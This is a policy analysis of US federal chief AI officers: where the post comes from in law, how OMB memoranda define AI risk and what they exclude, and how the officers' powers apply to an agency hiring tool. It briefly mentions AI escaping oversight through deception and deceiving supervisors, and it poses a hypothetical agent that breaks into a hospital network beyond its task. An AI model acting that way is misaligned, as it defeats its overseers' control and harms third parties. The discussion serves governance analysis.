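# US chief AI officers and the difference between governing AI use and governing AI risk

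## What chief AI officers are and how the post was created

Each US federal agency must designate a chief AI officer (CAIO) to lead its use of artificial intelligence and manage the risks of that use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management rules to federal agencies, created the requirement in March 2024. It applies to cabinet departments, small agencies and independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. Some CAIOs now have the title chief super intelligence officer because, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

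These officers oversee their own agency's use of AI. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who had spent four years on AI policy in the White House, gave senators a list of typical uses, including processing paperwork, answering customers through chatbots and predicting the paths of hurricanes (Parker, 2023, *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*). A mistake in any of these can hurt people, and somebody at the agency should answer for it. But having an officer responsible for AI risk at every agency doesn't settle who is responsible for catastrophic AI risk. The White House was still studying the subject in October 2026, when a new task force under the director of national intelligence had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

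Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm from AI, for instance through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control, whoever develops or uses the system. Much of the worry concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones are developed.

President Biden put a closely related idea into federal policy in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), under the name "dual-use foundation model". To count, a model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and uses across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or need only easy modification to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

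- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets
- escaping human control or oversight through deception

A model with the dangerous ability counted as part of the category even if its developer had added safeguards to try to stop users from using it.

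This definition is useful here because it depends entirely on what a model can do, so a model could meet every part of it without any federal agency ever using it. The definition isn't quite one of a frontier model, since a model some way behind the leaders could still meet it.

### Orders, memoranda and statutes

The legal source of the post matters because it settles who can change or abolish it.

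A statute is a law that Congress passes. It binds agencies and the president until Congress amends or repeals it, or until it reaches an expiry date set in its text. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, issued under authority that the Constitution and existing statutes already give the president. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it on the first day in office.

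An OMB memorandum ranks a level below. The director of OMB signs it and addresses it to the heads of agencies, who have to follow it. They have good reason to take it seriously because OMB, as Parker described its role, oversees their performance, procurement, financial management and information technology. OMB specified in both of its memoranda on the CAIO post that they govern only agencies' own use of AI and create no rights or obligations for the public, so a company that trains a frontier model takes on no duty under them.

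A memorandum can carry out an executive order, a statute, or both. The post of chief AI officer has survived largely because a memorandum can do both.

### From "responsible officials" to chief AI officers

The post began, without its current title, in *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which President Trump issued in December 2020, near the end of his first term. The order set out nine principles for AI in civilian government, including that it should be lawful, accurate, secure, and understandable to the people who use it. Each agency had 30 days to specify the "responsible official(s)" who would coordinate its work on the principles. Agencies also had to list their AI applications and fix or retire those that fell short, under plans approved by the responsible officials. The order did not cover the Department of Defense, agencies wholly within the intelligence community, or the independent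 regulators.

Later the same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which is printed in the notes to the U.S. Code. The act gave OMB 270 days to send agencies a memorandum on acquiring and using AI. That memorandum had to include "an identification of the responsibilities of agency officials managing the use of such technology". Each agency would then publish a plan to comply, and OMB would update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

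Congress came closest to creating the post in the phrase about officials' responsibilities. It assumed that someone at each agency would be managing AI, and told OMB to specify what those people were responsible for. But it did not require each agency to put one person in charge, or give the position a title.

OMB had not issued the memorandum when the 270 days ran out in September 2021. In December 2022 Congress passed a second law, the Advancing American AI Act. It had OMB require every agency except the Department of Defense to keep an inventory of its AI uses for five years, and it told OMB to consider the principles of Trump's 2020 order when writing the memorandum. A year later OMB still had not issued it. Without the memorandum, agencies could not write plans to comply with it, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which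 audits the government for Congress.

Parker testified to the Senate committee during this gap, in May 2023. She said the lack of guidance was slowing agencies down, and asked Congress to direct each agency to "hire and resource" a chief AI officer. This person would be the responsible official under the 2020 order, with a recognisable title and different expertise from someone who runs data or IT in general. An existing chief data or information officer could also hold the post. She also wanted a council where the officers would meet. Her reasons throughout were about helping agencies adopt AI well.

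Two months later Senator Gary Peters, who had chaired the hearing, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill along these lines. It would have written into statute the officers, a council of them, and an AI governance board in each agency.

In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to issue guidance requiring every agency to designate a chief AI officer. The officer would hold "primary responsibility" for coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks from that use, and would take over the duties given to agencies' responsible officials in 2020. The order also covers the risks of dual-use foundation models, but it assigns those to other officials.

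OMB met this deadline on the last day, March 28, 2024, when it issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum gave agencies 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. Some agencies already had one. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had its officer by November 2023, according to GovCIO Media.

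From the start, M-24-10 did more than carry out Biden's order. In a footnote, OMB extended the memorandum to independent regulatory agencies, which Biden's order, like Trump's before it, had exempted. OMB was following the two statutes, whose wider definition of "agency" includes these regulators.

### How the post outlived the order behind it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). This removed the instruction that had created the post but left in place M-24-10, a separate document with a partly separate basis.

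Three days later Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025). A fact sheet released with the order called Biden's policy "dangerous" and said it placed burdensome requirements on companies that develop and deploy AI. That criticism may help explain why the chief AI officers survived when much else in Biden's order did not. They placed no requirements on AI companies, and part of their job was to get agencies to use more AI, which the new administration also wanted.

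OMB issued the replacement, memorandum M-25-21, on April 3, 2025, about ten days late. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), rescinded M-24-10 and required the head of every agency to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer within 60 days, so agencies could keep the officers they had appointed under Biden.

OMB changed the legal basis it cited for the post. In 2024 it had written that agencies must designate an officer "as required by Executive Order 14110". In 2025 it tied the post to two of Trump's orders, Executive Orders 13960 and 14179, and said the AI in Government Act required the memorandum as a whole. Trump's 2020 order, which had called for "responsible officials", thus became part of the legal basis for a title that Biden had introduced.

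The legal basis for the post is a little less clear at the independent regulators. OMB covers them by relying on the statutes' definition of an agency, but the statutes don't mention a chief AI officer, and the 2020 order that OMB cites for the post exempts those regulators. OMB most likely reads its statutory duty to identify officials' responsibilities as broad enough to let it say who must hold them. That interpretation seems reasonable, though Congress did not spell it out.

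### What Congress has put into law

GAO went through the federal laws, executive orders and OMB guidance on AI in force in July 2025 and found 94 requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. It listed each with its source. For the duty to retain or designate a chief AI officer, the only source it gave was M-25-21. Several of the things that surround the post do have a statute behind them:

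| Element | Where it comes from | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in every agency | M-25-21 | OMB issues a new memorandum without it |
| The council of chief AI officers | M-25-21 | Lapses in April 2030 unless OMB extends it |
| "Responsible official(s)" for the 2020 principles | Executive Order 13960 | A president revokes the order |
| An OMB memorandum identifying the duties of officials who manage AI use | AI in Government Act | Congress repeals the duty, or the ten years of updates run out |
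| Agencies' public plans to comply with that memorandum | AI in Government Act | As above |
| The yearly inventory of AI uses | Advancing American AI Act; also Executive Order 13960 | The statutory duty runs out around the start of 2028; a president could revoke the order |

So a future OMB director could abolish the title, split the job among several people or return it to the chief information officers, all without asking Congress. The director would still have to keep issuing guidance on who manages agencies' AI and what their responsibilities are. GAO calculates that the next update is due by April 2027, which gives OMB an early chance to change the post.

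Congress has had chances to make the arrangement more durable. The Senate committee approved Peters's AI LEAD Act in July 2023, within two weeks of its introduction, but didn't formally report it until September 2024. Congress Docket's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act* (2023), lists no later action. In the House, Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, announced a companion bill in June 2024. A Connolly aide told FedScoop (2024) that it would codify the position in Biden's order and the OMB memorandum. The bill went to two committees the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *AI LEAD Act* (2024) lists no action after that. Both bills expired with that Congress in January 2025.

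No government-wide statute seems to have followed. When GovCIO Media updated its directory of the officers in October 2026, it still traced the post to Biden's 2023 order and the 2025 memorandum.

The AI LEAD Act, which did not pass, would have made the officers harder to remove, but it would not have put them in charge of frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, also lacked a statute in June 2026. That month, a House panel advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

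## What the federal rules mean by risk, and what they leave out

Both OMB memoranda require chief AI officers to oversee how their agencies manage "risks from the use of AI". In 2024, OMB gave that phrase a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary English, where it could cover nearly any harm in which AI played a part, including an attack that someone planned with a chatbot's help. Most of OMB's meaning is still in force.

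### The definition in M-24-10

OMB's definition covers risks related to the "efficacy, safety, equity, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, or lawfulness" of a decision or action that someone used AI to "inform, influence, decide, or execute".

An agency might use a model to score applications for disability payments. The model informs the decision whether to pay if a clerk reads the score before deciding, and makes the decision if software automatically refuses low-scoring applications. Either way, a refusal might be mistaken, unlawful, or impossible for the applicant to understand, and each of these is a risk from the use of AI. Most of the eight qualities in the definition concern good administration of this sort. Only "safety" refers directly to physical harm, but its inclusion means the definition covers deaths.

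Under OMB's rules, a risk also counts even if the AI only informs the decision, and even if a human oversees it. It counts if nobody can easily tell that a decision took place, for instance because software in the background "silently declines to take an action". A claims system that never forwards certain files to a human would be an example. A risk also counts if the people who make the decision, or are affected by it, don't know how much the AI influenced it.

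The definition then has a list of factors that can create these risks or make them worse:

- outputs that are inaccurate or misleading
- outputs that are unreliable, ineffective or not robust
- outputs that discriminate or have a discriminatory effect
- outputs that contribute to harmful or unsafe outcomes, including outputs that make it easier for people to do harm on purpose
- using AI for a task that it suits poorly, or in a setting for which nobody intended it
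- using AI where people reasonably expect a human to be mainly responsible
- people evading or manipulating the AI, for example by tricking it into misclassifying something

The fourth factor is the closest to catastrophic misuse. OMB writes that AI outputs may "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions", which resembles the first example in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, about making it easier for non-experts to acquire or use weapons. As a whole, the list describes tools that work badly and people who misuse them. It doesn't mention an AI system that deceives the staff supervising it, but such a system would probably count anyway, because its outputs would be misleading and OMB wrote that "at least" these factors matter.

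OMB ended the definition by limiting the term to risks that arise from using AI and that affect how decisions or actions turn out. The term "does not include all risks associated with AI". That sentence does not expressly exclude frontier risks. The examples that follow it are the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that developers use to train a model or that users enter into it.

The memorandum leaves out most frontier risks because OMB limited it, in the section on scope, to "a subset of AI risks", those that come from relying on AI outputs in "agency decisions or actions". The definition of risk doesn't include the word "agency". On its own, it would cover a private person who asked a chatbot for advice on an attack and then carried it out, since AI would have informed an unsafe and unlawful action. The scope section excludes that case because the attack isn't an agency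 action.

The scope section also leaves out problems that would be the same with any other software, such as the general security of federal information systems. If thieves copied a model from an agency's servers, that would mostly be a matter for cybersecurity policy.

Unlike Biden's definition of dual-use models, these rules set no capability threshold. OMB wrote that no system is too simple to qualify as AI, however few parameters it has. The definition mainly excludes software that follows human-written rules or only repeats an observed practice exactly. A small fraud-detection model and a frontier model are therefore both AI, and the duties depend on how the agency uses them. The switch to "super intelligence" hasn't changed this. Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name* that the September 2026 order left the existing legal definitions unchanged.

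### What M-25-21 kept

M-25-21 keeps the earlier definition of "risks from the use of AI" nearly word for word, but places it under the heading "Methods of Understanding AI Risk Management", two sections after the main list of definitions in section 5 of the appendix.

In 2025 OMB dropped "equity", which leaves seven qualities. It also narrowed the factor about discrimination from outputs with a discriminatory effect, the 2024 wording, to outputs that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic. OMB removed the words "at least" from the start of the list of factors, so it looks a little more like a complete list, although OMB doesn't say that it is.

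M-25-21 also drops the sentence about "agency decisions or actions". This has limited effect because both memoranda apply only to AI that agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire. In M-25-21, only that limit on scope excludes private misuse.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the 2025 memoranda as preserving the federal framework for managing risk. That is right for the definition of risk, but OMB made more changes to the categories of AI use that trigger extra safeguards.

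### From two categories to "high-impact AI"

Under either memorandum, the main safeguards, such as an impact assessment and testing before deployment, apply to only some of the AI uses that carry risk. In 2024, the covered uses fell into two categories.

AI counted as rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It counted as safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

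In 2025 OMB merged the two into "high-impact AI". This is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six subjects. White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), a fact sheet on the change, presented the single category as a way to track the uses that need "heightened due diligence". Most of the contents carried over:

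| What the AI affects | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights, civil liberties, privacy | Rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Education, housing, insurance, credit, employment | Rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Critical government resources and services | Rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Human life and health | Safety-impacting; names loss of life and "biological or chemical harms" | High-impact, as "human health and safety" |
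| Critical infrastructure | Safety-impacting; includes voting infrastructure | High-impact, together with "public safety" |
| Climate or environment | Safety-impacting | Not on the list |
| Strategic assets, including classified information | Safety-impacting | High-impact |

M-24-10 comes closest to the language of catastrophe in its entry on human life, which covers harm to whole communities as well as to individuals. OMB shortened that entry in 2025, but "human health and safety" is broad enough to include everything the longer version named. OMB also dropped the environment, which is a clearer loss. An AI system that released pollutants into an empty stretch of desert would have been safety-impacting in 2024. An agency would now have to find an effect on one of the other subjects to call it high-impact.

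Each memorandum also lists purposes for which OMB presumes an AI use falls in the category. M-24-10 lists 14 for safety and 14 for rights, and M-25-21 has a single list of 15. The new list has no counterpart to some of the older items, including detecting people's emotions, controlling industrial emissions and maintaining the integrity of elections.

The trigger for the presumption also changed. In 2024, the presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. In 2025, OMB applied it to AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. Read literally, the 2025 wording is a bit circular, because an agency has to determine whether the AI is a principal basis before it can presume that the AI is high-impact, and being a principal basis is already most of what high-impact means.

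### What "a principal basis" means

Much depends on the phrase "principal basis," which neither memorandum defines. In 2025 OMB added a footnote clarifying that AI can be part of a process in one of the listed areas without being high-impact, if its output isn't a principal basis for what the agency does. It also wrote that AI may be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave a detailed official interpretation of when an AI tool counts as high-impact. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should ask what actually supplied the justification for a decision. Suppose an AI tool summarises a job applicant's documents. If an official then reads the documents and reaches an independent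 conclusion, the justification comes from the documents and the official's judgment, so the tool generally isn't high-impact. If officials in practice just approve the tool's output, the tool is high-impact, even if a human signs off every time. OPM wrote the memorandum in consultation with OMB but noted that the views are its own and not official OMB determinations.

OPM wanted agencies to use more AI in hiring, and its chief information officer described some of them as "overly cautious". In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that a tool can significantly affect an outcome and still not count as high-impact. Agencies had often reasoned in their AI inventories that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make a decision, and he saw similar reasoning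 in OPM's memorandum.

OPM's test is stricter than that reasoning, because it depends on what officials actually do with the output. Still, Anex-Ries has a point, and OMB's definitions support it. A summary that leaves out one job from a résumé could get an applicant rejected. OMB counts that as a risk from the use of AI, because its definition includes AI that merely informs a decision, but the safeguards do not necessarily apply. OPM relies on officials to check the original documents with an open mind. In M-24-10, OMB called the failure to do so "automation bias", the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and ignore contrary information, but M-25-21 does not define the term.

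The same gap exists for dangerous uses as for ordinary paperwork. An AI system that advises an engineer on whether to shut down a reactor is clearly a source of risk in OMB's sense, but whether it is high-impact depends on how independently the engineer decides.

### Four activities that both memoranda exclude

OMB took four kinds of agency work out of both memoranda, even where the work involves AI.

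The two memoranda do not cover regulation of AI outside government. If an agency wrote a rule requiring companies to test their frontier models, neither memorandum would govern how the agency wrote it. M-25-21 refers agencies to a separate OMB memorandum from 2020 for guidance on that kind of work.

The memorandum also excludes assessments of an AI application made because its provider is the target, or potential target, of a regulatory, law enforcement or national security action. For example, OMB explained that the memorandum does not cover an agency examining an AI tool to find out whether the tool breaks the law, but does cover the agency using that tool to assess somebody else.

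OMB also excluded the development of metrics, methods and standards for testing AI when these are for the general public or the government as a whole. A footnote in M-24-10 gives methods for "red-teaming AI capabilities" as an example. Red-teaming means attacking a system or probing it for dangerous behaviour to find its weaknesses. M-25-21 keeps the exclusion but omits the footnote.

The last exclusion is the use of AI in basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular AI application for the agency. The rules don't cover a government biologist who uses AI to study how proteins fold, but they do cover a team building a model to sort the agency's own grant applications, even at the research stage.

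The first three exclusions cover regulating someone else's AI, investigating its maker, and working out how to measure it. They therefore remove from the CAIO rules most of the tools a government could use to deal with a company that has a dangerous model. OMB's December memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats these three exclusions and adds one for cases where an agency examines an AI application because a criminal suspect used it.

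The statutory definition of an agency also leaves out government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories that do national defense research. Some of the most hazardous research the government funds could therefore fall outside the rules. It is hard to tell how much, because the memoranda also apply to AI that others use on an agency's behalf, which might bring some of that research back under the rules.

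### National security systems

Neither memorandum covers AI while it is a component of a national security system. The term comes from a statute. NIST's *national security system*, an entry in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the wording. It refers to information systems that an agency or its contractor uses or operates, where their function, operation or use involves any of these:

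- intelligence activities
- cryptologic activities (codes and codebreaking) related to national security
- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system

It also takes in systems that are critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.

The exclusion covers only national security systems, so the Department of Defense, which has a chief AI officer, must still follow M-25-21 for its other AI, such as a tool that screens civilian job applicants. Intelligence agencies have a wider exemption. OMB encourages them to apply the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI but doesn't require it, even for systems that the statute wouldn't count as national security systems.

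### Five cases

The definitions and exclusions are easier to judge against specific uses of AI. The five here range from routine administration to mass death, and the result for each is the same under both memoranda.

| Case | Do the memoranda cover it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that decides benefit claims | Yes, with extra safeguards | The agency acts on the model's output |
| AI that runs the safety functions of a federal dam | Yes, with extra safeguards | The agency relies on the AI to operate the dam |
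| A private model that helps someone make a pathogen, with no agency involved | No | No agency develops, acquires or uses the AI |
| An agency that tests that model to set public standards | No | Exclusion for test methods for general use |
| AI inside a weapons system | No | Exclusion for national security systems |

The benefits model is the kind of use OMB had most clearly in mind. Both memoranda include decisions on eligibility for government benefits on the presumed list. If the model's output settles the claim, that output is a principal basis for a decision about somebody's access to a critical service, so the use was rights-impacting in 2024 and is high-impact now. A model that only summarised the file for a claims officer would be a closer call. By the logic OPM applied to hiring, it would not be high-impact if the officer worked from the underlying evidence.

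Dams are the first item on the 2024 safety list, next to electrical grids and nuclear reactors. M-25-21 refers more generally to the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, and a large dam would almost certainly qualify. If the AI opens the dam's gates without human judgment, its output is clearly a principal basis for the action.

A dam failure could kill thousands of people, so this case shows that the rules aren't confined to minor harms. But neither memorandum would apply if a private utility owned and ran the dam, even if the software and the fault were identical and the flood just as deadly. A federal agency might well regulate that dam, but writing safety rules for the utility's AI would be the kind of work that OMB excluded.

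The pathogen case has the largest possible harm of the five, but the memoranda don't cover it, because a private person takes the harmful action with a private company's product and no agency has relied on the model. Some of OMB's wording does fit the case. The model lowers the barrier to an intentional and harmful action, and the 2024 list includes "biological or chemical harms."

The factor about lowering barriers seems most likely to be meant for cases like an agency's own public chatbot. If the chatbot told a visitor how to grow a dangerous organism, the agency would have put the AI to use and the harm would have come through one of its services.

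If an agency is a customer of the company in question and its officials use the same model to draft letters, the rules cover that drafting. They don't require the agency's CAIO to supervise what the model tells everyone else. M-24-10 did weakly connect an agency's use of a model to the model's effects on other people. It encouraged agencies to put risk management requirements into contracts for generative AI, "particularly for dual-use foundation models". The suggestions included adequate testing and safeguards, and results from red-teaming against unsafe or deceptive outputs. A developer that met such terms might have made the model safer for all its users. This was only a recommendation, and OMB left it out of M-25-21.

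Suppose an agency obtains that model and probes it for knowledge of pathogens, to develop a test that any laboratory could use. The memoranda still don't govern the work, even though a federal agency is now running the dangerous model on its own computers. That is because the agency is finding out what the model can say about pathogens, and isn't relying on its answers to make a decision about anyone.

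The boundary is less clear if the facts change slightly. A one-off check of a single company's model that produces no general method doesn't fit the wording about standards as well. It might still count as research, or as an assessment of a potential enforcement target. If government scientists followed the model's instructions with live material to see whether they worked, their work would come close to another item on the presumed list, the "design, development, or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents". The research exclusion would probably still cover that work, though OMB hasn't discussed the case.

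AI that forms an integral part of a weapon is a component of a national security system, so neither memo covers it. It is slightly odd, then, that both lists of presumed purposes include the use of force. M-24-10 lists "applying kinetic force", and M-25-21 lists attack or active defense that could cause significant injury. OMB doesn't explain which uses these items are meant to cover. They may cover law enforcement or guarding buildings, where the equipment might not belong to a national security system.

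Weapons do have their own rules in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons that both memoranda cite. In June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the secretary of defense, 90 days to update the directive. It set the same deadline for a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, which should be as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate.

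Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted this memorandum and an order on AI security from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach. The memorandum's text only partly supports that reading, since it also calls for giving national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". But it does require that AI in this field be "steerable" and "controllable", and it defines "controllable" to mean that a system can be monitored and corrected. This language is closer to the worry about losing control of AI than anything in the definition of risk that civilian CAIOs work with.

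### Where severity comes in

In all five cases, whether the rules cover a harm depends on how it was caused. M-24-10 counts loss of life and biological harm, but only when they result from an agency's reliance on AI. The rules therefore cover a benefit claim wrongly refused because an agency relied on AI, but they can exclude a deliberate epidemic that had nothing to do with such reliance.

Once the rules cover a use of AI, the severity of its effects helps determine whether it is high-impact and so needs the extra safeguards. Considering coverage first and severity second is sensible for an office whose job is to manage agencies. It also means the CAIO rules include no step for identifying the country's worst AI risks.

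The only time M-25-21 makes agencies consider what outsiders might do with a model is when they are deciding whether to release it. Agencies generally have to publish their custom AI code as open source where practicable, and OMB's definition of that code includes models and their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Agencies are exempt if sharing the code would create an identifiable risk to national security or public safety, so an agency that built a model with dangerous biological knowledge could keep it private. This duty covers only an agency's decision to publish its own code, and the memorandum places no such duty on a company that releases an equally dangerous model.

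The definition plainly covers some catastrophic risks. If an agency put an AI agent in charge of part of the power grid and the agent caused a long blackout, the agency's reliance on AI would have produced the harm. This would be true even if no human had approved the action or noticed it at the time.

The wording is harder to apply to an agent that does something unrelated to its task. Suppose an agency's agent, while processing invoices, broke into a hospital's network without being told to. The break-in would result from the agency's use of AI, but it would be hard to call it a decision that the agency used AI to make, and M-24-10 covered only agency decisions and actions. M-25-21 doesn't repeat that limit, so its definition is a little easier to apply to such an agent. OMB has not said whether it intended this.

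## What the officers can do, and with what staff and standing

When M-25-21 covers an agency's use of AI, the agency's CAIO has some say over whether the use goes ahead, though less than the title suggests. Most of the duties OMB lists are advising, coordinating and keeping records. The officer is the agency head's senior adviser on AI, maintains the yearly inventory of AI uses, advises on AI spending and represents the agency on outside bodies. The officer also sets up the agency's procedures for high-impact AI, meaning uses that need extra safeguards, and oversees compliance with them.

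OMB sets a minimum rank for the officers. At the CFO Act agencies, the two dozen or so largest, the officer must belong to the Senior Executive Service or hold an equivalent post. At other agencies the minimum is grade 14 of the General Schedule, one grade below the top of the ordinary civil service pay scale. An agency can give the job to its chief information officer or another existing official if that person has "significant expertise in AI". OMB doesn't explain how an agency should judge this expertise.

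### Decisions the officer controls

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The CAIO makes only some of the decisions that determine whether these practices apply to a particular tool.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who finds out |
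|---|---|---|
| A use on the presumed list isn't high-impact | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO in writing | The public, in summary; OMB on request |
| A use is high-impact after all | The CAIO, at any time | The CAIO's central record |
| A pilot can run without the minimum practices | The CAIO | The agency's central record |
| The agency can skip a minimum practice for one system | The CAIO, who can't delegate the decision | OMB within 30 days; the public, in summary |
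| The remaining risk of a high-impact use is acceptable | An official at the "lowest appropriate level" | The impact assessment carries the signature |

An official who concludes that a use presumed to be high-impact doesn't qualify has to notify the CAIO but doesn't have to wait for permission. The CAIO can overrule the official later.

A pilot must be of "limited scale and duration", a phrase OMB doesn't define further. People who might interact with the AI should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency still has to apply the minimum practices where practicable.

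Waivers have stricter conditions. To waive a required practice, the CAIO must assess the risks of the specific system and conclude in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time.

Together these powers come close to a veto over programs that ignore the safeguards. The CAIO can declare a tool high-impact and refuse to waive any of the safeguards, and OMB's rules then require the agency to stop using the tool if it doesn't comply. But if a program's managers test the tool, complete the assessment and sign to accept the remaining risk, OMB gives the CAIO no express power to stop them, even if the CAIO thinks the risk is far too high. An agency could grant that power in its own policy.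 Otherwise the CAIO would have to persuade someone more senior.

The governance board is one place to do that. Each CFO Act agency must have one, with the deputy secretary or an equivalent official as chair and the CAIO as vice-chair. Its members include the officials responsible for cybersecurity, budget, legal advice, privacy and civil rights. OMB doesn't require the board to approve individual uses of AI, and it doesn't require smaller agencies to have a board.

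The officers of the CFO Act agencies meet in the Chief AI Officer Council, alongside representatives of the White House science office and the director of national intelligence. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, leads the council, according to its *Leadership & Members* page. The council coordinates AI use outside national security systems, helps agencies comply with OMB's rules, and shares templates and examples, but OMB didn't give it authority over any agency's decisions. In a 2026 review of OMB's guidance on AI and privacy, GAO suggested that agencies could use the council to exchange good practice.

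### A hiring tool, from purchase to appeal

Hiring is a good example of how the process is supposed to work, because OPM's August 2026 memorandum covers it in detail. OPM wanted to make hiring faster. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's post explaining the memorandum, puts the average time to hire at 87 days; the government's target is under 80.

Suppose a department expects 3,000 job applications and wants to buy a tool that scores every applicant. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the department must treat the tool that way unless an official documents why the score isn't a principal basis for any hiring decision.

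OPM believes that scoring tools typically aren't high-impact if they meet certain conditions. Each score must be traceable to the applicant's own answers and to the crediting plan, the agency's adopted scheme for awarding points. An official must be able to review how the tool arrived at the score and certify that the plan yields it. The agency must also ensure that the official would reach the same result from the source documents.

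It isn't obvious how an official could meet these conditions and still save much time. An official who checked 3,000 scores against the original applications would be doing most of the work the tool was meant to replace. OPM does let officials review the derivation of a score "in summary form", which is faster but makes it easier to approve scores without thinking about them.

Say this vendor's model produces a score out of 100 that nobody can trace to the crediting plan. By OPM's reasoning, the score itself then underpins the decision, and the department should treat the tool as high-impact even if an official certifies every result. The hiring office documents this for the CAIO, and OPM's memorandum includes model wording that it can adapt. (If the office had reached the opposite conclusion, it would still have had to check that the tool applied veterans' preference correctly and was accessible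 to applicants with disabilities.)

The department might want to try the tool on a small scale first. In that case it needs the CAIO to certify a pilot.

Before full deployment, the department must test the tool in a way that reflects how it will perform in practice. Vendors often won't share their code or training data, so OMB says the department can instead send the tool queries and examine the outputs, or give the vendor test data and examine the results. Here, testers might submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether the scores differ.

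The impact assessment comes next. The department has to write down:

- the purpose of the tool and its expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- whether the data and the model are suitable for that purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce any harm
- costs and expected savings
- when it will reassess the tool

A department reviewer who didn't help develop the tool then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the person who will accept the risk, but OMB doesn't require that person to resolve them.

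The person accepting the risk signs the assessment. OMB encourages agencies to choose somebody accountable for the result the AI is supposed to improve, so here it would probably be a senior official in human resources. That official knows the work and will have to deal with the consequences of bad hires, but also benefits if hiring gets faster and may never hear from the good applicants the tool rejected.

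Once the tool is in use, the department has to keep testing it and have people review it periodically, partly to catch later changes. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, for example, earlier test results may no longer be a good guide to how the tool behaves. The staff who read the scores need training to interpret them, and the department has to provide suitable human oversight.

Rejected applicants should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The department can extend an existing appeals process to cover the tool. OMB's seven practices don't separately require the department to tell applicants that AI scored them, so some might not know they had a reason to appeal.

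If the department can't carry out one of these steps, it can ask the CAIO for a waiver. In OPM's template for the request, the department identifies the practice, explains why following it would raise risks or obstruct critical work, and describes the controls that would remain, such as audit logs and checks on a sample of results.

If the hiring office accepts from the start that its tool is high-impact and asks for neither a pilot nor a waiver, the CAIO might never make a decision about the tool. The officer's influence would come from having designed the procedure and from any advice people chose to take.

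### "Change agents and AI advocates"

The White House fact sheet that accompanied M-25-21 said that CAIO roles, previously "overseeing layers of bureaucracy", "are redefined to serve as change agents and AI advocates". In a related announcement from the White House (2025), Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing processes for agencies' slowness to adopt AI. In M-25-21 itself, OMB similarly wanted CAIOs to "champion their agency's AI goals".

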